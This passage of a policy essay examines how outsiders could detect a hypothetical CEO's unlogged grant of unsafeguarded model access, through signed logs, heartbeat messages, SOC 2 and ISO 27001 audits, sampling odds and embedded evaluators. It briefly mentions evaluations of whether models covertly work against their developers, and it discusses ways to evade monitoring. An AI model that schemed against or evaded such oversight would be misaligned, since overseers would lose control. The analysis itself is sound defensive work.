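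*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a similar gate for consequential actions by AI agents, such as prescribing a drug or releasing software. The agent first receives a random identifier for a single action. It then collects signed statements from independent sources, for example that a security scan found nothing serious. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so nobody can use it for another action or after it expires. A central hub refuses the action unless every required statement is present and valid, and it logs its decision. The paper includes a working prototype but reports no trial at a real company.

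With a gate like this in front of the weights, the chief executive's exception would go through these steps:

1. The chief executive gives the order. The administrator writes a new policy that names the three people and removes the second approver. The form won't accept a blank expiry date, so the administrator enters one two weeks away.
2. The administrator adds the policy to the log, and the company gives the auditor the full entry.
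3. The witness checks that the new log head extends the last one, and signs it.
4. The servers load the new policy, and their chips sign reports that cover both the software and the policy's hash.
5. The key service checks the reports, the proof of logging, the witness's signature and the expiry date, and releases the key.
6. The three people start using the model without its safeguards.

If the administrator skips the log, the key service doesn't release the decryption key at step 5, so servers with the new policy can't decrypt the model. Servers with the old policy still require two approvers.

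The witness receives only hashes, so its signature doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has read the entry. The key service could also require a signed receipt from the auditor for the full text. The auditor's system should probably issue these receipts automatically. If the auditor could withhold one, she would have a veto over the company's access decisions, and fewer companies would agree to the arrangement.

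The chief executive still gets the change she ordered, perhaps a minute later than before, and neither the witness nor the auditor has to agree with it. But she can no longer get it without someone outside the company holding a record of it, which may be enough to make her reconsider or write down a better reason than "temporary testing exception".

Key releases should also expire. Otherwise, a server could keep the key forever, and the exception's expiry date in the log would have no practical effect. If the server had to request the key again every day, the exception would end within a day of that date, even if everyone had forgotten about it. Salfeld-Nebgen discusses the related gap between checking a fact and acting on it. Short expiry times limit how much can change in that gap, but they don't remove it.

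The key service needs the same scrutiny as the servers. The auditor should be able to request a report from its chip at any time and check that the measurement in it matches that of the version she has examined. New versions of the key service should also go through the log, because whoever writes its software decides what counts as proof.

### An emergency route that notifies an outsider

Apple offers no emergency access to its Private Cloud Compute servers. That is easier for a company whose servers are supposed to delete each request after answering it. An AI company has more reasons to need quick access. An engineer may have to repair a broken machine while the witness is offline, or safety staff may need to examine a model that is doing something dangerous. If the normal route can't handle these cases, staff will probably build another one that may not have a log.

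Access can be removed before the change is logged. If the company discovers that a thief is using an account, the enforcement point should block it immediately and log the change afterwards, because waiting for proof of logging would mainly help the thief. The log entry still matters because someone could abuse this process to lock out the safety team.

If access rules may need to be loosened urgently, the company can log an emergency policy in advance, specifying who may invoke it, what access they get and for how long. When one of them invokes it, the key service immediately releases the key and sends a signed notice to the auditor. The key service has to send the notice itself, because an engineer dealing with an outage may forget to, and a chief executive may deliberately withhold it.

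An immediate release can't wait for the auditor to confirm that the notice arrived, so the company can make the first release short, perhaps an hour. The key service would extend it only after the auditor's system had acknowledged the notice. An engineer would then have an hour to fix the machine even if the network was down. The chief executive could also use this route for her overnight test of the model, and the auditor would hear about it the same night.

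Staff may also start using the emergency route for ordinary changes. If they use it three times a week, the auditor will soon see the notices as routine and stop reading them closely. It helps to count the uses and to have a written explanation of each one within a few days. A company with many emergencies should probably make its normal route faster.

### What it costs to wait

A design that refuses unlogged policies has to wait until the log entry is safely on disk. In Beshane's measurements, the median wait was 16 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took about 30 milliseconds or more. The policy check took less than a thousandth of a millisecond, so nearly all of the time was spent making the record.

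The prototype writes one entry at a time to keep the entries in order, so adding workers didn't raise its throughput of about 240 entries a second. It lengthened the median wait from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 16 with four and 32 with eight. A rate of 240 entries a second would be too slow for logging every step of a busy AI system, but it allows more than 20 million entries a day, which is plenty for changes to access policies and for key releases.

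These times cover only the disk of one Apple M4 Pro machine and don't include sending anything to a witness. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that collecting statements from several outside services adds delay and engineering work, but gives no figures. Even if the witness took 30 seconds to sign each log head, the hypothetical company's 400 changes a year would wait a total of three hours and 20 minutes, and most of the delays would go unnoticed.

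Breakdowns are the larger problem. When a write fails, Beshane's prototype stops completely, because skipping the failed entry would leave a gap in the numbering. At an AI company, a full disk could therefore block every new grant of access until somebody fixed it. In its faster mode, which skips the wait, the prototype marks its signed receipts to show that the record is not yet durable. An emergency grant could carry a similar label, so the auditor would know to check later that the full entry had arrived.

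### What refusal leaves uncovered

The key service controls only the encrypted copy of the weights, so it cannot control a copy that has already left the system. The weights also exist unencrypted on the machines that train the model. To keep the log complete, a company has to apply the same rules to those machines, which is harder because researchers constantly change the software on them.

People can also carry out orders that need no change in access. If the chief executive asks an employee who already has permission to run the model for her, the access policy stays the same, so the access log records nothing. Usage logs might show what the employee asked the model to do, but someone would have to judge whether it was part of the job. Salfeld-Nebgen admits a similar limit. The hub checks that the declared conditions hold for a declared action, but it can't detect whether someone is taking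 a legitimate action for a bad purpose.

The gate also covers only what the company has put behind it. Salfeld-Nebgen lets each organisation decide which actions count as high-risk, and at an AI company the leadership would normally make that decision. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every place the weights exist and compare it with the list of places the key service controls.

The company could also replace the enforcement software with a version that doesn't check the log, or switch off logging. Hardware attestation reveals a replacement to anyone who requests a report and knows which measurement to expect. If nobody requests one, the replacement could run undetected for months. Having the system send auditors reports on a schedule is more reliable than having auditors request them regularly.

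### Making silence mean something

A week without entries in an access log may mean that nobody changed anything, or that the log stopped working. Numbering the entries helps only with gaps in the middle. Beshane's prototype checks the numbers each time it restarts and rejects a log that goes from entry 5 to entry 7, even if every remaining entry is valid. If the log ends at entry 5, no number is skipped, so the numbering can't show whether later entries are missing.

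Regular "still running" messages solve this problem. The enforcement point sends an outsider a signed message every hour, say, even if nothing has changed. Each message contains the time, the message's number, the latest log head and a fresh hardware attestation. If one doesn't arrive, the outsider knows that something is wrong, though not necessarily what. The same program that grants access and writes the log should send the messages, since a separate program could keep sending them after the logging had failed.

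The interval between messages limits how long a failure can go unnoticed. With hourly messages, the outsider will learn within about an hour that logging has stopped, whereas a yearly audit might not reveal it until many months later. More frequent messages shorten the gap but cause more false alarms, because networks fail for ordinary reasons. If one message in 1,000 went missing by chance, hourly messages would cause about nine false alarms a year. Waiting for two missed messages in a row would cut that to roughly one a century but delay detection by another hour. Outages often last longer than an hour, so the true number would be higher, but an auditor could still handle the false alarms.

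The company and the auditor also have to agree in advance on what happens after a missed message. For example, the agreement could require the company to explain the gap within a day and let the auditor compare the settings from before and after it. Without such an agreement, the auditor will get used to occasional gaps, and a deliberate one will look like a network fault.

### The dispute at the National Labor Relations Board

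A dispute at the US National Labor Relations Board is partly about whether somebody switched off logging. The board is a federal agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices and runs union elections. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise government technology. That April Daniel Berulis, who worked on the board's technology staff, alleged in a disclosure to Congress that DOGE staff had arrived in early March and gained access to the board's systems.

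Michigan Public (2025) reported that, according to the disclosure, the accounts gave essentially unrestricted permission to read, copy and alter data. A member of the technology staff suggested activating them in a way that would let the board track their use, as its security policies required, but was told to stay out of DOGE's way. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the allegation that DOGE employees had disabled tracking measures. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), Berulis also said that someone appeared to have tampered with the logging used to audit users and that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the network.

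The agency's spokesperson denied this account, saying that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to the agency's systems and that an internal investigation had found no breach (MPR News, *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data*, 2025). The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, then opened an investigation.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, published findings on a different period. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covers 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two people were formally assigned to the board as its DOGE team. They asked for access to seven personnel systems, and the board approved two of the requests. GAO checked the sign-in logs for their main network accounts and found that neither had ever signed in. Board officials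 said the two had not picked up their laptops.

This doesn't settle what happened in March, because GAO left the earlier weeks to the inspector general. GAO also couldn't verify how much access the two people were due to receive, because the board had deleted their accounts on the two systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. According to the board, one account would have let its holder create users, change other employees' access and purge documents.

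A Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) goes further and says that the deletion removed the records of what DOGE members had accessed and when. GAO says only that it could not verify the level of access, and it did have the sign-in logs for the main accounts. The inspector general's investigation was still open when the article appeared in July 2026.

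If Berulis is right, an employee who happened to be looking noticed the gap in the record and was willing to go to Congress. If the agency is right, it has had to answer a serious accusation for more than a year without a record that outsiders would accept as conclusive. Hourly signed messages to an outside party would have helped in either case. A break in the messages in March 2025 would have supported his account of the logging, and an unbroken series would have counted against it. An outside copy of the account permissions would also have let GAO check them after the board deleted the accounts.

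## What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits would show

Many companies already pay outsiders to check how they change access. Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and the auditors for both look at how the supplier grants access, keeps logs and approves changes. At the hypothetical company, both audits would probably miss the chief executive's exception, because auditors mostly compare what a company does with rules it wrote itself and usually check only a small sample of changes. They may also not look at the systems that hold an unreleased model.

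### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants, sets the criteria for SOC reports, which only licensed accounting firms can issue. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, the reports date from 2011 and give customers of cloud providers, payroll processors and similar firms an independent view of the controls over their data.

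An examination goes roughly like this:

1. The company chooses which system the report will cover. Security is always one of the subjects, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.
2. Management writes a description of the system and its controls. It also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria.
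3. The auditor judges whether the controls would meet the criteria if people followed them.
4. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests whether people did follow them over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 1 examination skips this step and covers only the design of the controls on a single date.
5. The auditor writes an opinion. A Type 2 report also lists each test and its result.

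A Type 1 report would be nearly useless for catching the chief executive, because it could confirm that the company had a two-approver rule on 31 March but not that anyone followed it the next day.

Three groups of SOC 2 criteria apply to access policies. CC6 requires a company to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, taking into account least privilege and separation of duties. CC7 covers monitoring for unusual events and responding to them, and CC8 covers how the company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems. The AICPA adds "points of focus", which describe what good controls tend to include. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes a 2022 revision of these points that stresses separation of duties, so that nobody approves or tests their own change. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points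 of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point. The company and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

None of these criteria requires two people to approve the use of a model without its safeguards. The company makes that rule itself and lists it among its controls, and the auditor then tests it.

When a control fails a test, the auditor lists a deviation, and management can include a response in the report. A deviation doesn't necessarily change the overall opinion, so a report with a clean opinion could well list one unapproved change in a sample of 25. If a deviation is serious enough that the company missed one of the criteria, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which means the company met the criteria except in that respect. An adverse opinion means the failures were widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't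 get enough evidence to form an opinion.

Customers therefore have to read the whole report. The Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* notes that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, although companies often display it like one.

But the AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to specified parties who know enough about the system to understand them, in practice usually customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. A company can also publish a shorter SOC 3 report, but it leaves out the individual tests and their results. Customers may also receive the SOC 2 report long after a change was made. If the audit period runs from January to December and the auditor finishes in February, they would learn about a change made in early January about 13 months later.

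### What an ISO 27001 certificate adds

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body (an auditing firm, usually accredited by a national authority) examines the company and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years.

A company seeking ISO 27001 certification first defines the scope, which is the part of the organisation that the certificate will cover. It then assesses the risks there and decides how to treat each one. The results go into a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company considers necessary and records whether each is in place. Annex A of the standard's 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any out.

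Several of these controls overlap with an access policy. The company has to restrict privileged access, protect and analyse its logs, and follow a set procedure for changing its systems. It also has to grant, review and remove access rights in line with its own access policy, so the certifier would be checking the hypothetical company against a document that the chief executive can order to be rewritten.

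ISO 27001 also lets a company accept a risk instead of reducing it. The managers responsible for a risk, called risk owners, have to approve the plan for treating it and accept whatever risk remains. Anthropic's statement that sophisticated insiders are out of scope for ASL-3 is the kind of decision a company could record this way. A certifier would check that the right manager had accepted the risk and that the company had followed its own method for assessing it, but would have less basis for objecting that the manager was wrong to accept it.

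After issuing the certificate, the certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system. Between visits, the company must tell the certifier without delay about anything that could affect its ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner, the departure of key managers or a major change to how it manages security. A change affecting three accounts on one model probably wouldn't qualify. The company would find it harder to justify not reporting that the chief executive had abolished the approval rule for the whole research division.

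The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or if it refuses a surveillance audit. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months, after which the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope if the company hasn't fixed the problem. Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is still valid, including outsiders who can't get a SOC 2 report. But a valid certificate doesn't reveal which problems the certifier found, and a certifier would be unlikely to suspend a large company's certificate over one bad access change.

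### An exception that follows the rules

Suppose that the SOC 2 auditor does come across the chief executive's exception. The outcome depends on how the company has worded its control. It might read:

> Two approvers must authorise any use of a model without its safeguards. The head of security may approve documented exceptions.

The change passes because the head of security approved it and the ticket gives a reason. The auditor might suggest giving exceptions an expiry date, but the company's control doesn't require one.

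If the second sentence were missing, the auditor should report a deviation. Management could reply that the business need was urgent and that it would revise the procedure. The next year's description would then contain the second sentence, and the same kind of order would pass the audit. A careful customer could notice the new wording by comparing the two reports. Management also has to describe significant changes to the system during a Type 2 period, but the company might not consider this one significant.

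Vague rules are even harder to break. If a control said only that the company "may" log grants of access, like the line in OpenAI's framework, the company would pass any test of it whether or not it logged them.

The Trust Services Criteria still set a minimum. If one subordinate of the chief executive can waive a control for the company's most dangerous model, an auditor could decide that the control is too weak, since the subordinate can hardly refuse the chief executive. But the client would oppose that judgement and could hire a different firm next year. The client's position would be stronger because the criteria don't mention this situation.

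### What a sample of 25 can find

In most SOC 2 examinations, the auditor wouldn't see the exception in the first place. Suppose that she draws 25 of the hypothetical company's 400 changes at random and that only one of the 400 is improper. The chance that her sample includes it is

25 / 400 = 6.25%

With three improper changes, the easiest method is to work out the chance of missing all of them. The sample leaves out 375 of the 400 changes. The first improper change is among those with probability 375/400. If it is, the second is among the remaining 374 of 399, and so on:

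P(miss all three) = 375/400 × 374/399 × 373/398 ≈ 0.824

The auditor therefore draws at least one of the three with a probability of about 17.6%. Larger samples help, but slowly:

| Changes drawn from 400 | Chance of drawing a single improper change | Chance of drawing at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 15% | 38.7% |
| 100 | 25% | 57.9% |
| 200 | 50% | 87.6% |
| 380 | 95% | over 99.9% |

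Auditors sample to find out whether a control generally works, and a sample of 25 does that fairly well. If staff had ignored the rule in 40 of the 400 changes, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. But management override is rare by nature. If the chief executive breaks the rule in only one of the 400 changes, the sample will usually miss it and the control will pass.

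The auditor also has to recognise the change as improper. If she would do so half the time when the change is labelled "temporary testing exception", the chance of exposing it falls to about 3%.

The auditor can do much better by sampling the accounts that can run models without safeguards instead. If there are 60, a random sample of 25 has about an 81% chance of including at least one of the three new names. She could also read all 60 names and ask why each person is on the list. The names stay there until somebody removes them, whereas the change itself appears only in one year's records.

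The auditor could also review every change that an executive requested. If there were 12 in the year, that would take less work than a sample of 25, and it would include the chief executive's exception if the entry named her as the requester. She could get around this by having the head of security make the request. It is safer to select changes by their effect, for example every change that removes an approver, has no expiry date or admits someone to a model without safeguards. A program can find these by comparing the settings before and after each change, regardless of the reason the administrator entered. The auditor can still draw 25 of the others at random, so that nobody can count on an ordinary-looking change going unread.

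### Changes missing from the list

These percentages apply only if the improper change is on the list the auditor receives, which the company usually exports from its own ticket system. If the administrator changed the settings without opening a ticket, the auditor could read all 400 entries and still not find the change.

Auditors know about this problem and try to check that a list is complete before they sample from it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describes such a check for AI models. An auditor gets the company's list of every model it developed or modified during the period and compares it with the logs of training jobs, the stored model designs and the systems that put models into service. A model that appears in the training logs but not on the list needs an explanation.

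An auditor could look for unlisted access changes by comparing the tickets with the enforcement point's log. Comparing the settings at the start and end of the year would also reveal an unlisted change, unless somebody had reversed it before the year ended. But if the company controls both the tickets and the log, someone could edit both.

An append-only log would make the auditor's list much more trustworthy. She would take a log head that a witness had already signed before telling the company which entries she wanted to see, so the company couldn't drop an awkward entry after learning she had picked it. The log works best with an enforcement point that rejects unlogged policies.

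### Whether research systems are in scope

SOC 2 reports cover the systems a company uses to process its customers' data. A business that sends its files to an AI company's model wants to know who can read those files, and it can find that in a report on the customer-facing service. The machines researchers use to train and test the next model may hold no customer data, so the company can leave them out of the report without misleading customers.

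The chief executive's three people would be working on those machines. Once the company releases the model, the servers that answer customers' requests also hold copies of its weights, and an auditor of the commercial service would have more reason to examine access to those copies. The version without safeguards might still be stored elsewhere, under different rules. An AI company could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even though no auditor had ever examined the access policy for its most dangerous models.

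ISO 27001 also lets the company set the scope, within limits. The certificate states the scope, often in a single sentence, and a phrase such as "the provision of AI services to business customers" would leave it unclear whether a research cluster is covered. The system description in a SOC 2 report gives more detail, but it may exclude parts of the system that other firms run. If the model weights are stored in a rented data centre, the reader may also need the cloud provider's report.

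The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors in its guidelines to confirm that an audit's scope includes a company's model training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. It also tells them to verify that the company signs its model weights, tracks versions, and can detect unauthorised configuration changes and unusual access. These checks are sensible, but the guidelines don't require any company to buy an audit that includes them.

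Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells these audits, so she has an interest in buyers demanding more thorough ones, but the warning fits AI companies well. To avoid the mistake, a customer or regulator could ask an AI company whether its report covers the following:

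- unreleased models and the machines that train them
- versions with reduced safeguards, including helpful-only ones
- employees' own use of the models
- the emergency route and the people who can invoke it.

The AICPA is revising its criteria, partly because of AI. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft adds points of focus on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning and training data management. None of the additions Umesh lists is specifically about who may run or copy a model. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, which would be a good opportunity to propose one. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms may adopt them earlier.

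### Reports that promise speed

A SOC 2 report's value depends on the quality of the work behind it, and accountants have begun to worry about that quality. The *Journal of Accountancy*, which the AICPA publishes, describes dozens of software vendors that promise SOC 2 "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign a report, so they send clients to firms that can, some of which are small. Their marketing sometimes implies thousands of reports a year.

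Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the journal that some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. The journal also warns that a rushed auditor may rely too much on inquiry, which means asking the client and accepting the answer. That would be a particularly bad method at the hypothetical company, because the auditor would probably question the head of security, who approved the exception.

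Most of the people quoted in the article work for competitors of the cheap firms, which is a reason for some caution. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more companies. The critics partly agree, because a tool that pulls settings directly from a client's systems gives the auditor better evidence than a folder of screenshots.

The AICPA has responded to the problem by changing how accountants check each other's work. In the United States, accounting firms that do this kind of work undergo peer review, in which an outside accountant examines some of their past engagements. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, the reviewer may compare several files, often about five, from different partners. If the risk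 assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't fit them to each client, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may have to accept outside reviews of its engagements. The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews early, from June 2026.

The most serious accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In a post titled *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver published what they described as a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. The post alleges that the company hosts web pages listing security measures its clients never put in place. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the central claims are that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. These allegations come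 from one anonymous writer, not a court or regulator. IANS notes that if they are true, the companies that relied on the reports may bear the legal risk.

A leading AI company would probably hire a well-known audit firm, partly for its name, so fabricated evidence is a smaller worry than commercial pressure. The company pays the auditor, chooses the scope and can take its business elsewhere. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors that an arrangement with a software vendor can threaten their independence if it limits their ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. A chief executive could impose similar limits without a vendor, for example by ruling that the newest model's logs are too sensitive for outsiders to see. If those logs were in scope and the auditor couldn't test the control any other way, the auditor should qualify the opinion or decline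 to give one, and readers would learn that something was missing. But if the company had left the logs out of scope from the start, the auditor could still give a clean opinion.

### The AICPA's pairing with AIUC-1

In October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents. The two organizations claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy lists it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

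AIUC-1 involves much more technical testing than SOC 2. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while an audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that qualified later, says auditors examine the deployed agent's code, configuration and logs. Before accrediting Sensiba, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which sells AI for customer service.

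AIUC-1's quarterly tests might catch a weakened safeguard within three months, but only in the particular agents it certifies, like the one that answers Cresta's customers. The chief executive's exception would leave those agents unchanged. The tests would find nothing wrong because they would send hostile prompts only to the version with safeguards, while three people elsewhere in the company used the version without them.

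AIUC-1 also has the same problems with scope and payment as SOC 2. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and which tools and data flows to include. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That gives them a reason to be strict about the losses they insure, but little reason to care who inside a developer can run an unreleased model, unless someone has bought insurance against that.

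### Why the ordinary audits are still worth having

Defenders of SOC 2 stress that the accountants who sign its reports can be held accountable for them. Mondaq's *SOC 2 isn't a software feature* argues that the value comes from independent, licensed firms, which software can't replace. Accountants have to follow professional standards on evidence and conflicts of interest, and a state board can discipline those who don't. Newer kinds of AI assessment often lack such rules. Desai complains that the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, doesn't define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires.

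Shared criteria also let a customer compare two suppliers, or the same supplier in different years, which is hard when each company designs its own reports.

The audits also create records. Because an auditor asks for tickets every year, the hypothetical company has a ticket, a named approver and a stated reason for a settings change that the administrator might otherwise not have written down. Management has also signed an assertion about its controls. If the exception comes out later through an employee or a lawsuit, investigators can compare that assertion with what happened, and a manager who knowingly signed a false one would have to explain why.

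A company that wanted to be strict could use the same freedom that lets others be lax. Since it writes its own controls, it could put this one in its SOC 2 description:

> Any change that removes an approver for an unreleased model expires within 14 days, and an independent director receives a copy within one day.

The auditor could then test every such change instead of a sample, because there would be only a handful a year. An exception with no expiry date would fail the test even if the head of security had approved it. The chief executive could have the control deleted, but the deletion would appear in the next description, and a large customer could make keeping the control a condition of its contract.

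## Auditors and evaluators with deeper access

Some outsiders now see much more of an AI company than a SOC 2 auditor does. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, work inside Anthropic on company hardware. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of outside assessors. But these evaluators mostly study what the models do, and the reported terms of their access don't mention records of changes to access rules.

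### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a much fuller kind of audit. An outside party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Some of its many authors work for organisations that carry out or certify AI assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have an interest in demand for such work.

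The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor could draw the wrong conclusions about a company from an accurate assessment of one system. A developer keeps many versions of its models, and some internal tools have broader permissions than the public product, so a good result for the flagship model may be misleading about the rest. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its training machines and stored weights less protected.

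How much of this an auditor can check depends on her access and her time. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What she has to assume | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | use of several versions of one system, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff | the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 | now |
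| AAL-2, moderate | months at least | deeper access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of governance decisions, interviews across departments | the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | several years | full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system, process or decision | the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
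| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, hardware attestation, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | nobody has an entirely new way of evading the checks | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. The dates are their estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

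### When an auditor would find the exception

An AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly miss the chief executive's exception. She has only a few weeks, spends most of them testing how one system behaves, and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. If she asked who may run the newest model without its safeguards, the head of security could show her the written rule, which still requires two approvers.

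At AAL-2, the auditor has a fair chance of finding the exception, because she compares policies with what people do and the administrator might mention it in an interview. If she asked for the list of accounts that can run the model without safeguards, she would see the three names. But she might not sample that list, and Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor at this level can't detect problems in systems she hasn't sampled, or long-running concealment.

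The auditor might also arrive too late. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of slow-changing matters, such as governance and security, once or twice a year. If the chief executive gives the order on a random day, the next yearly audit starts six months later on average and then takes months to finish. The exception has no expiry date, so it would still be there to find, but by then the three people could have been using the model for most of a year.

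AAL-3 is the first level at which someone should reliably find the exception, probably within days. The auditors review major decisions as they happen, and Brundage and colleagues include "safety exceptions" among these, along with training runs and deployments. Automated tools watch for configuration changes. The auditors can also read internal communications about safety and security, so they might see the chief executive's message to the head of security even if the ticket looked harmless.

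Auditors could still miss the exception if the agreed threshold for a significant change is too high. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on which changes should trigger a new review. A company might propose counting only changes that affect at least 50 accounts, in which case the exception, which affects three, would not trigger one. The contract should therefore define as significant any change that removes an approver for a model without safeguards, however few people it admits. AAL-3 auditors also assume that their monitoring works, but the chief executive could have somebody switch it off.

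AAL-4 auditors don't assume that the company is honest. They would rely on tools like the logs and chip reports described earlier. Brundage and colleagues expect these auditors to detect even hidden systems "with safeguards removed", and intend this level for very demanding uses, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

So the exception could easily go unnoticed at both of the levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now. A company could fix this without waiting for AAL-3 by hiring an AAL-2 auditor and also sending her every access change as it happens. This borrows one small part of AAL-3 and adds little work, because 400 entries a year is about eight a week.

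### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside a developer instead of access for a single test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outside evaluators the deepest access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

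METR's access at Anthropic may or may not include access-change records. These records don't fall into any of the excluded categories, but a risk assessment team has no obvious need to know which administrator added whom to which group, and many companies would limit that information to the security department. If METR's staff can't open the log, they would have to ask for it, and someone who reports to the chief executive would decide whether to share it.

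METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, and those in the middle tier receive more information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A SecureBio reviewer would have no reason to look at the exception unless it involved a model that could help someone make such a weapon, and even then she might see only what Anthropic had written about the model.

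METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports from outside. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the materials used to review the February 2026 report: a version containing five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. These materials help a reviewer judge whether the company's argument holds up, but a reviewer who works from the company's own report can easily miss something the company left out.

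OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first phase and signed agreements with them on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, which includes checking whether any model has tried it during internal use. They might come across three accounts that use an unreleased model without its safeguards, but they wouldn't be looking for them.

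The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment, and thezvi worries that the company is backing away from Altman's pledge.

Another concern is the size of METR's team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. This is a fair objection to relying on six people for everything, but it applies less to access changes. At one minute per entry, one person could read a year's 400 entries in under seven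 hours.

### What they may publish

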